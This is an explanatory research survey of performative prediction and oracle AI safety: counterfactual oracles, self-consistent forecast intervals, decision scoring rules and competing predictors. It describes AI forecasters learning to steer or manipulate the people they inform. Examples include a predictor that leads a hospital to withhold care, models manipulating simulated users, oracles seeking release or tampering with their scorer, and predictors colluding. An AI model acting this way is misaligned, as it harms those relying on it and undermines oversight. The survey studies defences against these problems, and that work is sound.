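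Even this solution is unavailable when there are more than two possible outcomes, as when the regulator wants separate probabilities that the bank will survive, fail or merge with a rival. For any given strength of influence, no proper scoring rule can then guarantee that the forecast with the best expected score has an error below a certain level. When the influence is weak, that level is roughly proportional to its strength.

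Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes to see how large the errors might be. They generated 1,000 random linear formulas for how the outcome probabilities depend on the forecast, and computed the best forecast under the quadratic rule. The computation finished in time for 948 of them. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, was 0.100, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The average distance between the forecast and the fixed point was 0.152, equivalent to moving about 11 points. These figures describe randomly generated worlds in which forecasts often have a lot of influence, so we can't infer from them how far a real system would mislead anybody.

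### Retraining and stable forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two things developers might mean by the best model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the outcomes that would follow from its own use. A model is performatively stable if, once it has been used, no other model has a lower loss on the outcomes that followed. In the first bank's case, zero is optimal and 1/3 is stable. If the regulator has published 1/3 and a third of such banks have failed, no other number would have scored better on that record.

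Developers commonly retrain a system when its data changes, and this tends to lead to the stable forecast. Suppose a system starts by announcing a 0% chance of failure for every bank like the first. A tenth of them fail, so the next version announces 10%. The failure rate then rises to 17%, and later forecasts follow it through 17%, 21.9% and 25.3% towards 1/3. Each round of retraining closes 30% of the remaining gap, so the forecast is about 32.4% after ten rounds.

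Perdomo and colleagues proved when this works in general. The loss has to be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least at some minimum rate, γ, as the model moves away from its best setting. It also has to be smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data. Finally, the influence has to be limited. If ε is the greatest change in the distribution of outcomes per unit of change in the model, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point whenever

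ε < γ/β.

For a single forecast under the quadratic loss, γ and β are both 2, so the true probability must move by less than one point for each point the forecast moves. In the bank example it moves by 0.7 points, which meets this condition.

Retraining can fail to settle if any one of the assumptions is false. In the Covid example, the forecasts would alternate forever between 100% and 0%. In Oesterheld's bank run, the forecast influences the outcome too strongly near 60%. Retraining would lead to 10% from a starting forecast just below that figure and to 90% from one just above it, so the bank's prospects would depend on where the developers happened to start. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that even when the assumptions hold, retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so practitioners stop once the changes become small. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami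 found in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges faster and for a broader class of problems.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models are close together when the influence is weak. For the first bank, their bound allows a gap of up to 1.4, which rules nothing out because numbers between zero and one can't differ by more than one.

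### Which kinds of training reward influence

A score can favour influence without the training process ever acting on that fact. The difference is visible in the formula that tells a training program how to change the forecast. If p changes slightly, the first bank's expected loss changes at the rate

2(p − f) + 0.7(1 − 2p).

The first part comes from how far the forecast is from the truth, and the second comes from the forecast changing the truth. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes uses only the first part, because it treats each outcome as unaffected by the forecast. At the honest forecast of 1/3, the first part is zero and the second is 0.233, so a process that included the second part would push the forecast down.

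A system trained on a fixed archive can't improve its training score by influencing outcomes, because they happened before it made its forecasts. It can still give bad forecasts when people use it. Suppose nobody published forecasts in the period the archive covers, and a tenth of banks like the first one failed. The system will forecast 10%, and publishing that forecast will raise the true chance to 17%. An archive can also record the effects of earlier decisions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a medical dataset in which patients with asthma had a lower risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used a forecast based on such data to treat these patients less would put them in danger, even though training never rewarded the model for affecting patients.

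Retraining on outcomes that the system has influenced still uses only the first part of the formula if each round treats the latest outcomes as given, so it can approach the stable forecast instead of the best-scoring one. However, *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work in which naive retraining made models worse in such settings, and in which heavy reliance on a model's predictions raised its false positive rate once it trained on the resulting data.

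Reinforcement learning can teach a system to favor forecasts that affect outcomes in ways that improve its score. Suppose developers have a system publish different forecasts and reinforce those that score well. Announcing zero for the first bank will score better on average than announcing 1/3, so the system will learn to announce zero without ever representing the reason. The same method avoids this problem if the questions come from an archive, because no forecast can affect its own outcome.

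Selecting among models by their deployed performance has a similar effect, even if they all came from ordinary training. Suppose one model's announced forecast for banks like the first is 1/3, and another's, through some error, is zero. A company that tests each model on 1,000 such banks should expect Brier scores of about 0.222 and 0.100, respectively. If it keeps the model with the lower score, it will keep the one with the error.

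Krueger and colleagues tested this possibility in very small simulated environments. In one, a learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best immediate forecast for both was zero. But if the learner forecast more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other varied less at the next step and so was easier to predict. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best-performing 20% periodically replace the worst 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed accuracy on one number to make the other easier to predict.

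A second test rewarded a learner according to its present and previous moves. Cooperating lowered the immediate reward by half a point but raised the next reward by a full point. The learner was set to maximise only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. Ordinary training again passed and population-based training often failed. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move from the rewards that have followed it, failed in three of five runs even without selection among learners, cooperating 80–90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most of its rewards for cooperating came just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. Its estimate of the value of cooperating therefore included the benefit of the previous move. This shows that designing a learning algorithm to ignore future rewards does not ensure that it will.

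Their last experiment simulated a news site. The recommender was scored on predicting which articles users would click, but showing an article also increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Typically only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. The additional change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit their influence on users. Krueger and colleagues built this influence into the simulation, so the results can't be used to estimate how much real recommenders change their users. They do show that selecting for accuracy can increase the change without altering how the recommender is scored.

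They also tried moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's influence would mostly benefit another. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in most versions of the two small tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

Chat assistants have a related opportunity, since a reply affects what the user asks next. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example in which a company assigns each of two models to 100 users and counts usable replies. Both models produce the same number of usable replies to the first request, a routine email, but one writes so well that most of its users then bring it a difficult request, while most users of the other stay with routine ones. The better model ends with a lower success rate, 81.1% against 86.7%, although it is at least as good at both kinds of request. A company that chose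 by this test would keep the worse model because most of its users had kept to routine requests. Li points out that a model could also raise its score by steering users towards easier requests.

Li's case is a calculation, and Krueger's learners were tiny. Williams and Carroll provide more direct evidence that language models can learn to influence the people who determine their reward. Their models were rewarded for the approval of simulated users and learned to manipulate them. A forecaster scored on bank failures would have to act through depositors, and this longer chain of causes may give a much weaker signal. A single bot in a forecasting tournament probably has almost no effect on the events it forecasts. Selection for influence would become more of a concern if regulators, banks and depositors all relied on forecasts from the same few systems.

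A program could also search over forecasts explicitly, without any such signal from past successes. For each whole percentage from 0 to 100, it could estimate the bank's chance of failure if the regulator published that forecast, calculate the expected score, and then return the percentage with the best score. It would return zero the first time anyone ran it. It would need a good estimate of how depositors react, but any system needs one to forecast bank failures well. A slightly different program could use the same estimate to find the percentage that would be closest to correct once published, and would return 33%.

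In a toy experiment, Hudson included a forecast's effect on a simulated decision-maker in the training calculation, which adds the second part of the formula. Forecasts for the actions the decision-maker took became very accurate. Accuracy across all possible actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the benefit to the decision-maker stopped growing. The model had learned to steer the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results.

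Developers could avoid writing such a search or training on such a calculation, but Hudson notes that training might produce a search inside the model without anyone intending it. A model might also learn from historical data to give whichever forecast will score best, and keep doing so later, when its forecasts can change the outcome. Testing it on historical data would not reveal the problem, because forecasts can't change those outcomes and so the best-scoring forecast and the honest one are the same.

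## Removing the incentive to steer

A false forecast can get the best expected score only because publishing it changes the outcome. Developers could remove the incentive to steer by scoring a forecast only when nobody has read it. Alternatively, they could let people read every forecast but leave the system no choice about which one to give.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose the counterfactual oracle. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle cares only about its reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would bring the highest reward. If its operators always switched it off before anyone read its answer, it would gain nothing by manipulating them, but it would also have no reason to give useful answers.

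They therefore add a rare random event, which they call an erasure. Suppose it happens to 1% of the regulator's questions. In those cases nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. In the other 99% of cases the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then does the regulator read the answer. The reward is

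R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity she wants to know, o is the oracle's answer and S is the score.

The proof that this rewards honesty is short. The oracle can't affect whether an erasure happens, so its expected reward is the probability of an erasure times its expected score when there is one. Only the expected score depends on the answer. Let m and v be the mean and variance of F when nobody reads the answer. Under the quadratic score, −(F − o)², the expected score in an erasure is

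−v − (o − m)².

An answer that nobody reads can't change m or v, so the best answer is m, the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The same holds for every other proper scoring rule. The oracle can no longer improve its score by making the outcome less uncertain.

Suppose the first bank has a 20% chance of failing if the regulator publishes nothing. Announcing a zero chance would instead reassure depositors and cut the chance to 10%. In an erasure the oracle can't change the 20% chance, so it predicts 20%. When the regulator publishes that figure, the chance rises to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 24%.

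The oracle can also answer several questions at once, with a reward that adds up the scores, and it can choose which outcome to forecast. For example, the regulator might ask whether the bank is most likely to survive, fail or merge, and how likely that outcome is. For this question, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a score whose expected value rises with the probability of the chosen outcome. The simplest version is 2Fo − o², where F is 1 if the chosen outcome happens and 0 otherwise, and o is the probability the oracle states. Damani and colleagues later used the same formula, written differently, as a reward to train language models to state their confidence.

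### Twenty-six companies

To illustrate the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained an oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. It was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, which took a company's identity as input and produced a profit forecast. If nobody read the forecasts, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero. If investors and customers read a company's forecast, its profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from cases in which its forecast was erased before anyone read it.

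The trained network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on read ones. For a company that would make 6 if nobody read the forecast, the network forecasts 6. Once people read that forecast, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and repeated retraining on read forecasts would have led to it. Under this rule, every profitable company makes 30% more than the trained network forecasts once its forecast is read.

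The experiment shows what a counterfactual oracle learns to forecast, but it hardly tests safety, because a network like this, trained in the ordinary way, would have ignored its influence on profits even without erasures.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that the design amounts to supervised learning, the ordinary method of training a system on questions with known answers. An erasure means that the current question has become a training case. The oracle's output must not affect the correct answer it is compared with, and training must continue for as long as people use the system, so that it can adapt when the world changes. The design doesn't need a reward, and Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adapts it to a plain sequence predictor.

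Choosing the training cases at random has an advantage over training on an archive, which gradually goes out of date. Christiano, whom Dai quotes, argues that if the system can't tell in advance which questions will become training cases, there can be no noticeable difference between them and the rest. A system that behaves well on the training cases must therefore behave well on the others. This is a strong guarantee about how the system answers, but the answers can still become inaccurate once people read them, as when the bank's chance of failure moves from 20% to 24%.

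### What has to happen after an erasure

A counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody read its answer. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, concedes that such an answer might not mean anything real to us. In *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, a critical discussion of the design, one participant notes that a forecast can be arbitrarily wrong once people read it, depending on how strongly they react. The hope is that the effect will usually be small, because the oracle doesn't select forecasts for their influence on readers. It is four percentage points for the bank and would be zero for an electricity forecast that nobody acts on.

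The automatic scorer also limits what anyone can ask. It can look up a bank failure in a public register, but as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, the oracle can give a useful answer about whether a medical treatment works only if, after an erasure, doctors test the treatment and the result reaches the scorer. Getting advice is harder still, and *Contest* suggests an indirect method for someone choosing among a million research projects. She commits in advance to fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare them if there is an erasure, and she asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. The regulator could get advice on rescue plans in this way, but only if she were prepared to try randomly chosen plans on real banks.

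A commenter under Dai's post objected that a very capable oracle might also interfere with the scorer, which is a physical machine. Dai replied that there would be much less to attack if the scorer only measured the distance between a stored answer and an independently recorded outcome. But he came to think that training would have to produce a rather unnatural system, one that tries to minimise its error while ignoring any means it has of changing the correct answer. He also listed several other problems the design leaves unsolved, and considered Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim to have found a safe and useful oracle wrong or misleading.

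A more mundane problem is that a regulator whose forecast is erased still wants to know about the bank and may ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this. Suppose that after every erasure she gets a forecast of 20% from a second oracle and publishes it. If the bank's chance of failure is then 24%, the first oracle learns to forecast 24%, even though nobody reads the answers it learns from.

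In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe how this can happen without anyone breaking the rules. Two companies each use a counterfactual oracle to forecast the same prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own forecast, but takes into account that people will see the other one. In the bank example, if the second oracle forecasts 20%, the first forecasts 24%, the second then forecasts 26.8%, and the forecasts rise towards the fixed point of 33%. Neither oracle is rewarded for influencing people, so neither has an incentive to announce a false zero. But where there are several fixed points, as in the bank run that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, nothing prevents the two oracles from settling on the 90% forecast. A commenter under Dai's post suggests that separate groups would have to coordinate on one random draw, so that all their oracles' answers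 are withheld at the same time. Competing companies would then have to agree on when to go without forecasts.

Asking the same oracle again causes a similar problem, even if the operators rephrase the question. Rubi and Johannes add that its answers to related questions can reveal the hidden answer. For example, depositors might learn a good deal about the bank from a forecast for its largest creditor.

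In a comment on *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the design, a reader proposed as a remedy that the oracle assume all its future answers would be erased too. Armstrong replied that if each erasure has probability ε, n in a row have probability εⁿ, which is one in a million for a 1% chance of erasure and three attempts. Every answer would then describe this very unlikely world, in which the person asking would probably behave oddly out of frustration. He preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid people to ask again.

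But the system learns more slowly when erasures are rarer. At a rate of 1%, the regulator would need 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 training cases, and she would have to wait a year for each bank's outcome. Participants in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* also worry that giving zero reward for every answer people read would confuse the system. They suggest skipping those cases in training, and training the system on an archive first so that erasures are needed only to keep it up to date.

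Everything so far assumes that the oracle's reward is episodic, meaning it depends only on the present question. A reader of *Oracle paper* asked why the oracle wouldn't answer every question with a message designed to secure its release, since somebody would eventually read it. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before anyone reads the message, so a later release adds nothing to the oracle's reward. He thinks designers can arrange this because they choose the reward. But Krueger and colleagues also set their learners to maximise only the immediate reward, and some learners still learned to sacrifice it for later rewards.

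### Hiding the answer only in a model

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that never withholds its answer. The system first learns a model of the real world from past observations. It then makes a second model, the planning world, which is identical except that people always see a blank screen in place of the answer. It works out which answer would be most accurate in the planning world and displays that answer in the real one. For the bank, it would show the regulator 20%, the same forecast that Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle would make.

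The saving has a drawback, because the system must predict how people respond to a blank screen without having observed it. Holtman notes that the random erasures in the original design provide these observations. As a partial substitute, he suggests using records of occasions when people received an answer to a different question that told them nothing about the present one. The regulator's system could learn from weeks when she published a forecast about an unrelated insurer. But if she has always published something about the bank itself, nobody can directly check whether its chance of failure would be 20% or 15% if no forecast about it were read. As in the original design, the answers also become harder to interpret if people in the planning world respond to a blank screen by consulting a second oracle.

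### Reporting a range fixed by a rule

Before publishing a forecast, the regulator may want to know how likely the bank is to fail once she has published it. A counterfactual oracle does not answer that question. This leads to an objection to the whole approach, which is that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do, so there is nothing wrong with a forecast that influences events. On this view, the danger comes from letting the oracle choose among several forecasts that would each come true if published, because it could learn to use that choice to steer events.

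A proposal from 2026 removes the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule that people write down in advance. Let f(C) be the true chance of failure if the regulator publishes the set C. She could also publish only part of C, or nothing, and each of these reports would lead to its own chance of failure. The set is strongly self-consistent if these chances are exactly the numbers in it:

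C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Any report that uses only numbers from the set produces a chance of failure that is also in the set, and every number in the set is the chance of failure that some such report produces.

Several sets may meet this condition, and the rule selects the smallest, called the least fixed point. A larger set allows more reports, so it can only add to the chances they produce. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that any operation with this property has a least fixed point, even if people's reactions aren't smooth. If people react continuously, the oracle can build the set from nothing, provided that it also includes the limits the numbers approach. It starts with the chance of failure if the regulator stays silent, adds the chance that would follow from publishing that number, then tries every combination of the numbers it has, and keeps repeating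 this. If the forecast has no influence, the oracle finds only the ordinary forecast.

The rule gives an answer even in the simplified Covid example, where no single forecast is accurate. Cases are certain without a forecast, and repeated forecasting then alternates between 100% and zero, so the smallest self-consistent set contains only those two numbers. This answer is correct, but a health minister would learn very little from it.

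In a worked example from the proposal, a start-up's founder reacts to a forecast of its chance of success. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be accurate once she had reacted to it. Without any forecast the chance is 0.4, and a forecast that gives a wide range of probabilities unsettles her and pulls the chance back towards 0.4. Repeated forecasting leads down to 0.1 if it starts just below 0.8, and up to 0.9 if it starts just above. Since 0.4 is below 0.8, the least fixed point includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. It is also awkward to report, because it consists of the interval from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered separate points above that. An alternative rule, which requires the set to include all three self-consistent values, gives everything from 0.10 to 0.90.

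Restricting the oracle to intervals gives tidier answers. The interval theorem needs three conditions:

- the true probability varies continuously with a single published number;
- a higher published number never lowers it;
- publishing a range never produces a reaction outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it.

The smallest self-consistent interval then runs from the probability if nobody hears a forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. The start-up example does not meet the third condition, because ambiguity itself affects the founder. If it didn't, the interval would be 0.10 to 0.40.

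The bank meets the first two conditions, and we can suppose that it meets the third. Repeated forecasting raises the chance of failure from 20%, its value if nobody reads the forecast, to a third, so the oracle reports a range of 20% to 33%. However depositors interpret this range, the chance of failure ends up inside it, between 24% and 33%. The calculation also works if the oracle rounds outwards to whole percentages at each step, in which case the upper end rises through 24%, 27%, 29%, 31%, 32% and 33% and stops at 34%.

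| Report for the first bank | Published | Chance of failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected score when people read it | 0% | 10% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 20% | 24% |
| Interval | 20–33% | between 24% and 33% |
| Single fixed point | 33% | 33% |

The rule ignores whether an outcome is good. In Oesterheld's bank run example, if the chance of failure without a forecast were 65%, the interval would be 65% to 90%. People must also still choose between the smallest set and the one that includes every self-consistent value, although they can do so once, in public, before asking any questions. One component of Bengio's Scientist AI design must sometimes choose among self-consistent forecasts, and a rule of this kind could determine its choice.

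Following the rule also requires knowing f, the chance of failure given each possible report. A trained network could estimate this, and developers could score its estimate for the published report against the outcome. This would reward only accuracy, as long as training did not also adjust the network based on which final answer the search reached. But the regulator publishes only one report at a time, so the network's estimates for all the others are extrapolations. The starting point is the chance of failure when she publishes nothing, and the most direct way to measure that is to withhold some forecasts at random, as the counterfactual oracle does.

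The counterfactual question is also useful in its own right, because someone who asks for a warning usually wants to prevent what it describes. Holtman observes that when we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we want its predictions to be self-negating. Suppose the regulator responds to warnings by lending to a weak bank. The bank has a 30% chance of failing if nobody forecasts anything, and publishing a probability p changes this to 0.3 − 0.5p. A counterfactual oracle says 30%, she lends, and the chance falls to 15%. The only single forecast that would come true is 20%, which understates the danger if she does nothing. If she reacts to the midpoint of a published range, the smallest self-consistent interval is 15% to 30%, which includes the 30% she needs but doesn't single it out.

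## Predictions used to choose between actions

People often consult a forecaster to help them make a decision. The regulator might ask how likely the bank is to survive if she merges it with the stronger rival, and how likely if she lends it money instead. These conditional forecasts also seem to avoid the problem of predictions changing what they predict. As Hudson points out, a forecast affects events through what people do in response, so a forecast that already specifies the response can't change the outcome it predicts. If only the regulator reads the forecasts, her action is the only response that matters.

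The forecasts can still affect which action she takes, and she will see the outcome of only that action. Suppose the bank would survive with probability 0.6 after a merger and 0.1 after a loan, and she takes whichever action has the higher forecast. If the predictor reports both probabilities accurately, she chooses the merger, and the expected quadratic loss is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If it reports 0.05 for the merger and 0.1 for the loan, she chooses the loan, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The predictor therefore gets a better expected score by understating the bank's chance of surviving after a merger.

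Out of 1,000 such banks, about 600 would survive with honest forecasts and about 100 with the false ones. The regulator couldn't detect the problem from her records, because a tenth of the banks she lent to would have survived, as predicted, and she would have no mergers to compare with the 5% figure.

This incentive exists only when the worse action has the more predictable result. An outcome with a 50% chance is the hardest to predict, so if a merger has a 60% chance of success, any alternative with a chance below 40% has a lower expected loss. If the merger had a 95% chance, its expected loss would be 0.0475, and honest predictions would get the best score.

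A predictor can score better by leading a hospital to withhold life-saving care, because death without the care can be easier to predict than survival with it. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, the care cuts the actual chance of dying from 90% to 20%. The best-scoring single forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the care. Separate forecasts with and without the care don't solve the problem. Honest ones lead the unit to provide the care, with an expected loss of 0.16. Falsely forecasting that the care would raise the risk above 90% leads the unit to withhold it and lowers the expected loss to 0.09.

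### Rules for a single forecaster

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem when the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it doesn't account for success being better than failure. In their example with the logarithmic rule, one action succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. Honest forecasts lead the decision maker to take the better action and give the forecaster an expected penalty of 0.69, but the forecaster can reduce this to 0.56 by understating the better action's chance of success enough that the decision maker takes the worse one.

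The same difficulty affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each possible action, the decision-maker acts on the final forecasts, and the market cancels all bets on the other actions. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is really 1/3. If she says so, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

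Chen and colleagues show that choosing at random can restore the predictor's incentive to be honest. The decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, then divides the predictor's loss by the chance of the action she took. If the regulator gives the merger a 99% chance and the loan 1%, she divides the loss by 0.99 after a merger and by 0.01 after a loan. The chances cancel, so the predictor's expected loss is always the sum of the expected losses for the two forecasts. Honest forecasts give 0.24 + 0.09, or 0.33. Changing the merger forecast to 5% raises the total to 0.63, so the predictor gains nothing from steering her towards the loan.

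The regulator must then sometimes make the loan even though she knows it is worse. In this example, that lowers the bank's overall chance of survival only from 60% to 59.5%. But if her options included freezing every bank account in the country, she would occasionally have to do that too. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can't reward honesty about every action unless every action has some chance of being chosen, and that the exceptions for a single expert are too rare to be much use. They also doubt that people would believe a decision-maker who promised to take a bad action at random. Making bad actions rarer reduces the harm, but Hudson notes that a model then needs far more training data to learn about them.

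*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids random choice by scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each action's consequences. The regulator might ask for a forecast of the results of an independent audit of the rival's capital, provided she will see them whether or not she merges the banks. She can then score the forecast and still always take the action that looks best. The quality of her decision will be limited by how closely the audit results are connected to the bank's survival.

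### Paying for good outcomes

Another way to keep the choice deterministic is to use a scoring rule that favours good outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rorke used the score 2Fo − o² for one of their oracles, and it works in the bank example. Let F be 1 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails, and let o be the forecast probability of survival under the action the regulator takes. An honest forecast of probability q has an expected score of q², which is 0.36 for the merger and 0.01 for the loan. The predictor therefore gets its highest expected score by telling the regulator that the merger is better and giving its true chance of success.

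*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, explains why such rules work. It proves that when an expert recommends an action and predicts its result, every rule that makes honesty optimal amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project. In the bank example, a forecast of o buys 2o shares for a total price of o², and each share pays one point if the bank survives. The expected profit is 2oq − o², which is highest when o equals q. The expert also wants the regulator to choose the action that makes the shares most valuable.

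These rules can only reward honesty about which action is best and how good its result will be on average. Suppose one rescue plan is sure to leave the bank in moderate health, while another has an even chance of full recovery or collapse, and the regulator values the two equally. The rule gives the expert no incentive to tell her which kind of plan she is getting. Any extra reward for describing the possible results accurately would favour plans with predictable results. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with a version of the quadratic score in which higher is better. If the best action has ten equally likely outcomes, an honest expert expects to score 0.1 for recommending it, but 1 for recommending a bad action whose outcome is certain.

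Someone also has to assign a number to every outcome, which is easy for a company that wants profit but hard for a regulator who must weigh depositors against taxpayers and the rival's shareholders. For the company, Chen and colleagues suggest offering the expert a percentage of the profit. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or her ability to report it honestly. The recommendation is scored on the actual outcome rather than on a reader's judgment, but this gives the system a stake in the outcome. A powerful system rewarded this way would be much closer to an agent than to a predictor.

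### Two predictors scored against each other

Hudson's joint scoring rules don't need such numbers. The regulator asks two predictors for forecasts, and each receives its own accuracy score minus the other's. With the quadratic loss, a predictor's score is the other's loss minus its own. A more predictable outcome helps both predictors equally, so it gives neither an advantage. With more than two predictors, each receives its own accuracy score minus the average of the others' scores.

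The regulator also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the regulator judges each action by the more favourable of its two forecasts and takes the action that looks best on that basis. The table shows the expected scores in the bank example, with each predictor's forecast for the merger listed before its forecast for the loan.

| Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Action | Score of predictor 1 | Score of predictor 2 |
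|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 10% | 60%, 10% | Merger | 0 | 0 |
| 5%, 10% | 60%, 10% | Merger | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| 5%, 10% | 5%, 10% | Loan | 0 | 0 |
| 60%, 90% | 60%, 10% | Loan | −0.64 | +0.64 |

If both predictors give too low a forecast for the merger, the regulator makes the loan, but either predictor could then gain 0.30 by forecasting truthfully. Hudson's proof generalises this reasoning. It concerns equilibria, which are sets of forecasts where no predictor can gain by changing only its own, and it assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities.

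In an equilibrium every predictor has an expected score of zero. With two predictors, this follows because each can get zero by copying the other and their scores always add up to zero. If some action looks better than the best action really is, the regulator takes an action whose most favourable forecast is false. Another predictor can then give that action's true probability without changing her choice and score above zero, so these forecasts can't be an equilibrium. If instead a predictor understates the best action, another can state the truth, which makes the regulator take that action, and again score above zero. So in any equilibrium the regulator takes the best action and every forecast for it is honest.

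The predictors have no incentive to lie about the actions she rejects, but only a limited incentive to be accurate about them. If the loan really had a 50% chance and one predictor gave it zero, the other could claim 61%, making her choose the loan, and win by about 0.24. Smaller errors may go unpunished. A decision-maker who needs accurate forecasts for several actions can choose among the actions at random, and Hudson's scheme lets her leave out any she would refuse to take. Accuracy across several actions would matter if developers used the forecasts to train another system to propose plans. A predictor that favoured predictable results would teach that system to propose predictable plans instead of good ones.

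Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only this kind of competition gives these incentives. Developers are therefore unlikely to get them by accident.

The actions have to be specific, because a forecast for "a loan" could still influence the size of the loan. This can make the list of actions very long, but the regulator can search it by repeatedly dividing it in half. For each half, she asks for a forecast of what will happen if her final choice comes from that half, and she keeps the half with the better forecast. A list of 1,000 rescue plans takes ten comparisons. If a predictor first forecasts which plan she will choose, she needs only one comparison, between that plan and all the others together.

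### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A neural network with random settings supplied the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences tended to choose the actions that looked best given the forecasts. In this simple setting, an ordinary predictor learned to steer the decision-maker's choices because training included each forecast's effect on the choice.

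Hudson compared this predictor with two competitive versions. One competed with an exact copy of itself, whose forecasts the training program treated as fixed. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts from one model. Both versions became more accurate for the chosen action and across all eight actions. They also kept improving the decision-maker's results after the ordinary predictor had stopped doing so.

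In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two different forecasts removed the steering faster and more completely than leaving the forecast's effect on the choice out of the training calculation. Competition with an exact copy worked about as well as leaving that effect out. Changing the scoring rule, the number of predictors or the way the decision-maker combined their forecasts made no major difference.

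The exact copy's success is expected, because two identical forecasts always have a score difference of zero. Changing the decision-maker's choice therefore can't improve the score, and the training program corrects only for inaccuracy. The dropout results are more informative, because the two forecasts could differ. But both came from one small model, and the experiments don't show how separately trained systems with different knowledge would behave.

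### Different knowledge and collusion

The guarantee can fail when one predictor has more information than the other. Suppose the regulator averages the two forecasts. Hudson proves that this is also safe for two equally informed predictors if her preferences meet a standard consistency condition. But suppose one predictor has the true probabilities, and the other has no information and forecasts 50% for everything, so its loss is always 0.25. If the informed predictor reports the true probabilities, the regulator merges the bank, and that predictor scores 0.25 − 0.24, or 0.01. If it instead forecasts 5% for the merger, the averages are 27.5% for the merger and 30% for the loan. The regulator then makes the loan, and the informed predictor scores 0.25 − 0.09, or 0.16.

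In general, if a predictor gives the true probability q for the chosen action and its rival forecasts r, the predictor's expected score is (r − q)². It gains by steering the regulator towards actions that its rival misjudges, much as the energy trader steered the company towards solar. Hudson lists the case where predictors have different information as an open problem, and considers it less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model. Two models of similar ability would probably make fewer large errors, so the reward for steering would be smaller, but it wouldn't disappear.

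Cooperation between predictors can help or harm. Suppose 20 predictors all give the merger a 0% chance and the loan 10%, and the regulator averages their forecasts. No single predictor can change her choice, because even if one gave the merger 100% and the loan 0%, the averages would be 5% and 9.5%. If two predictors did this together, the averages would be 10% and 9%, so she would merge the bank, and both would profit at the expense of the other 18. Hudson shows that allowing groups to cooperate in this way extends the guarantee for averaged forecasts to any number of predictors.

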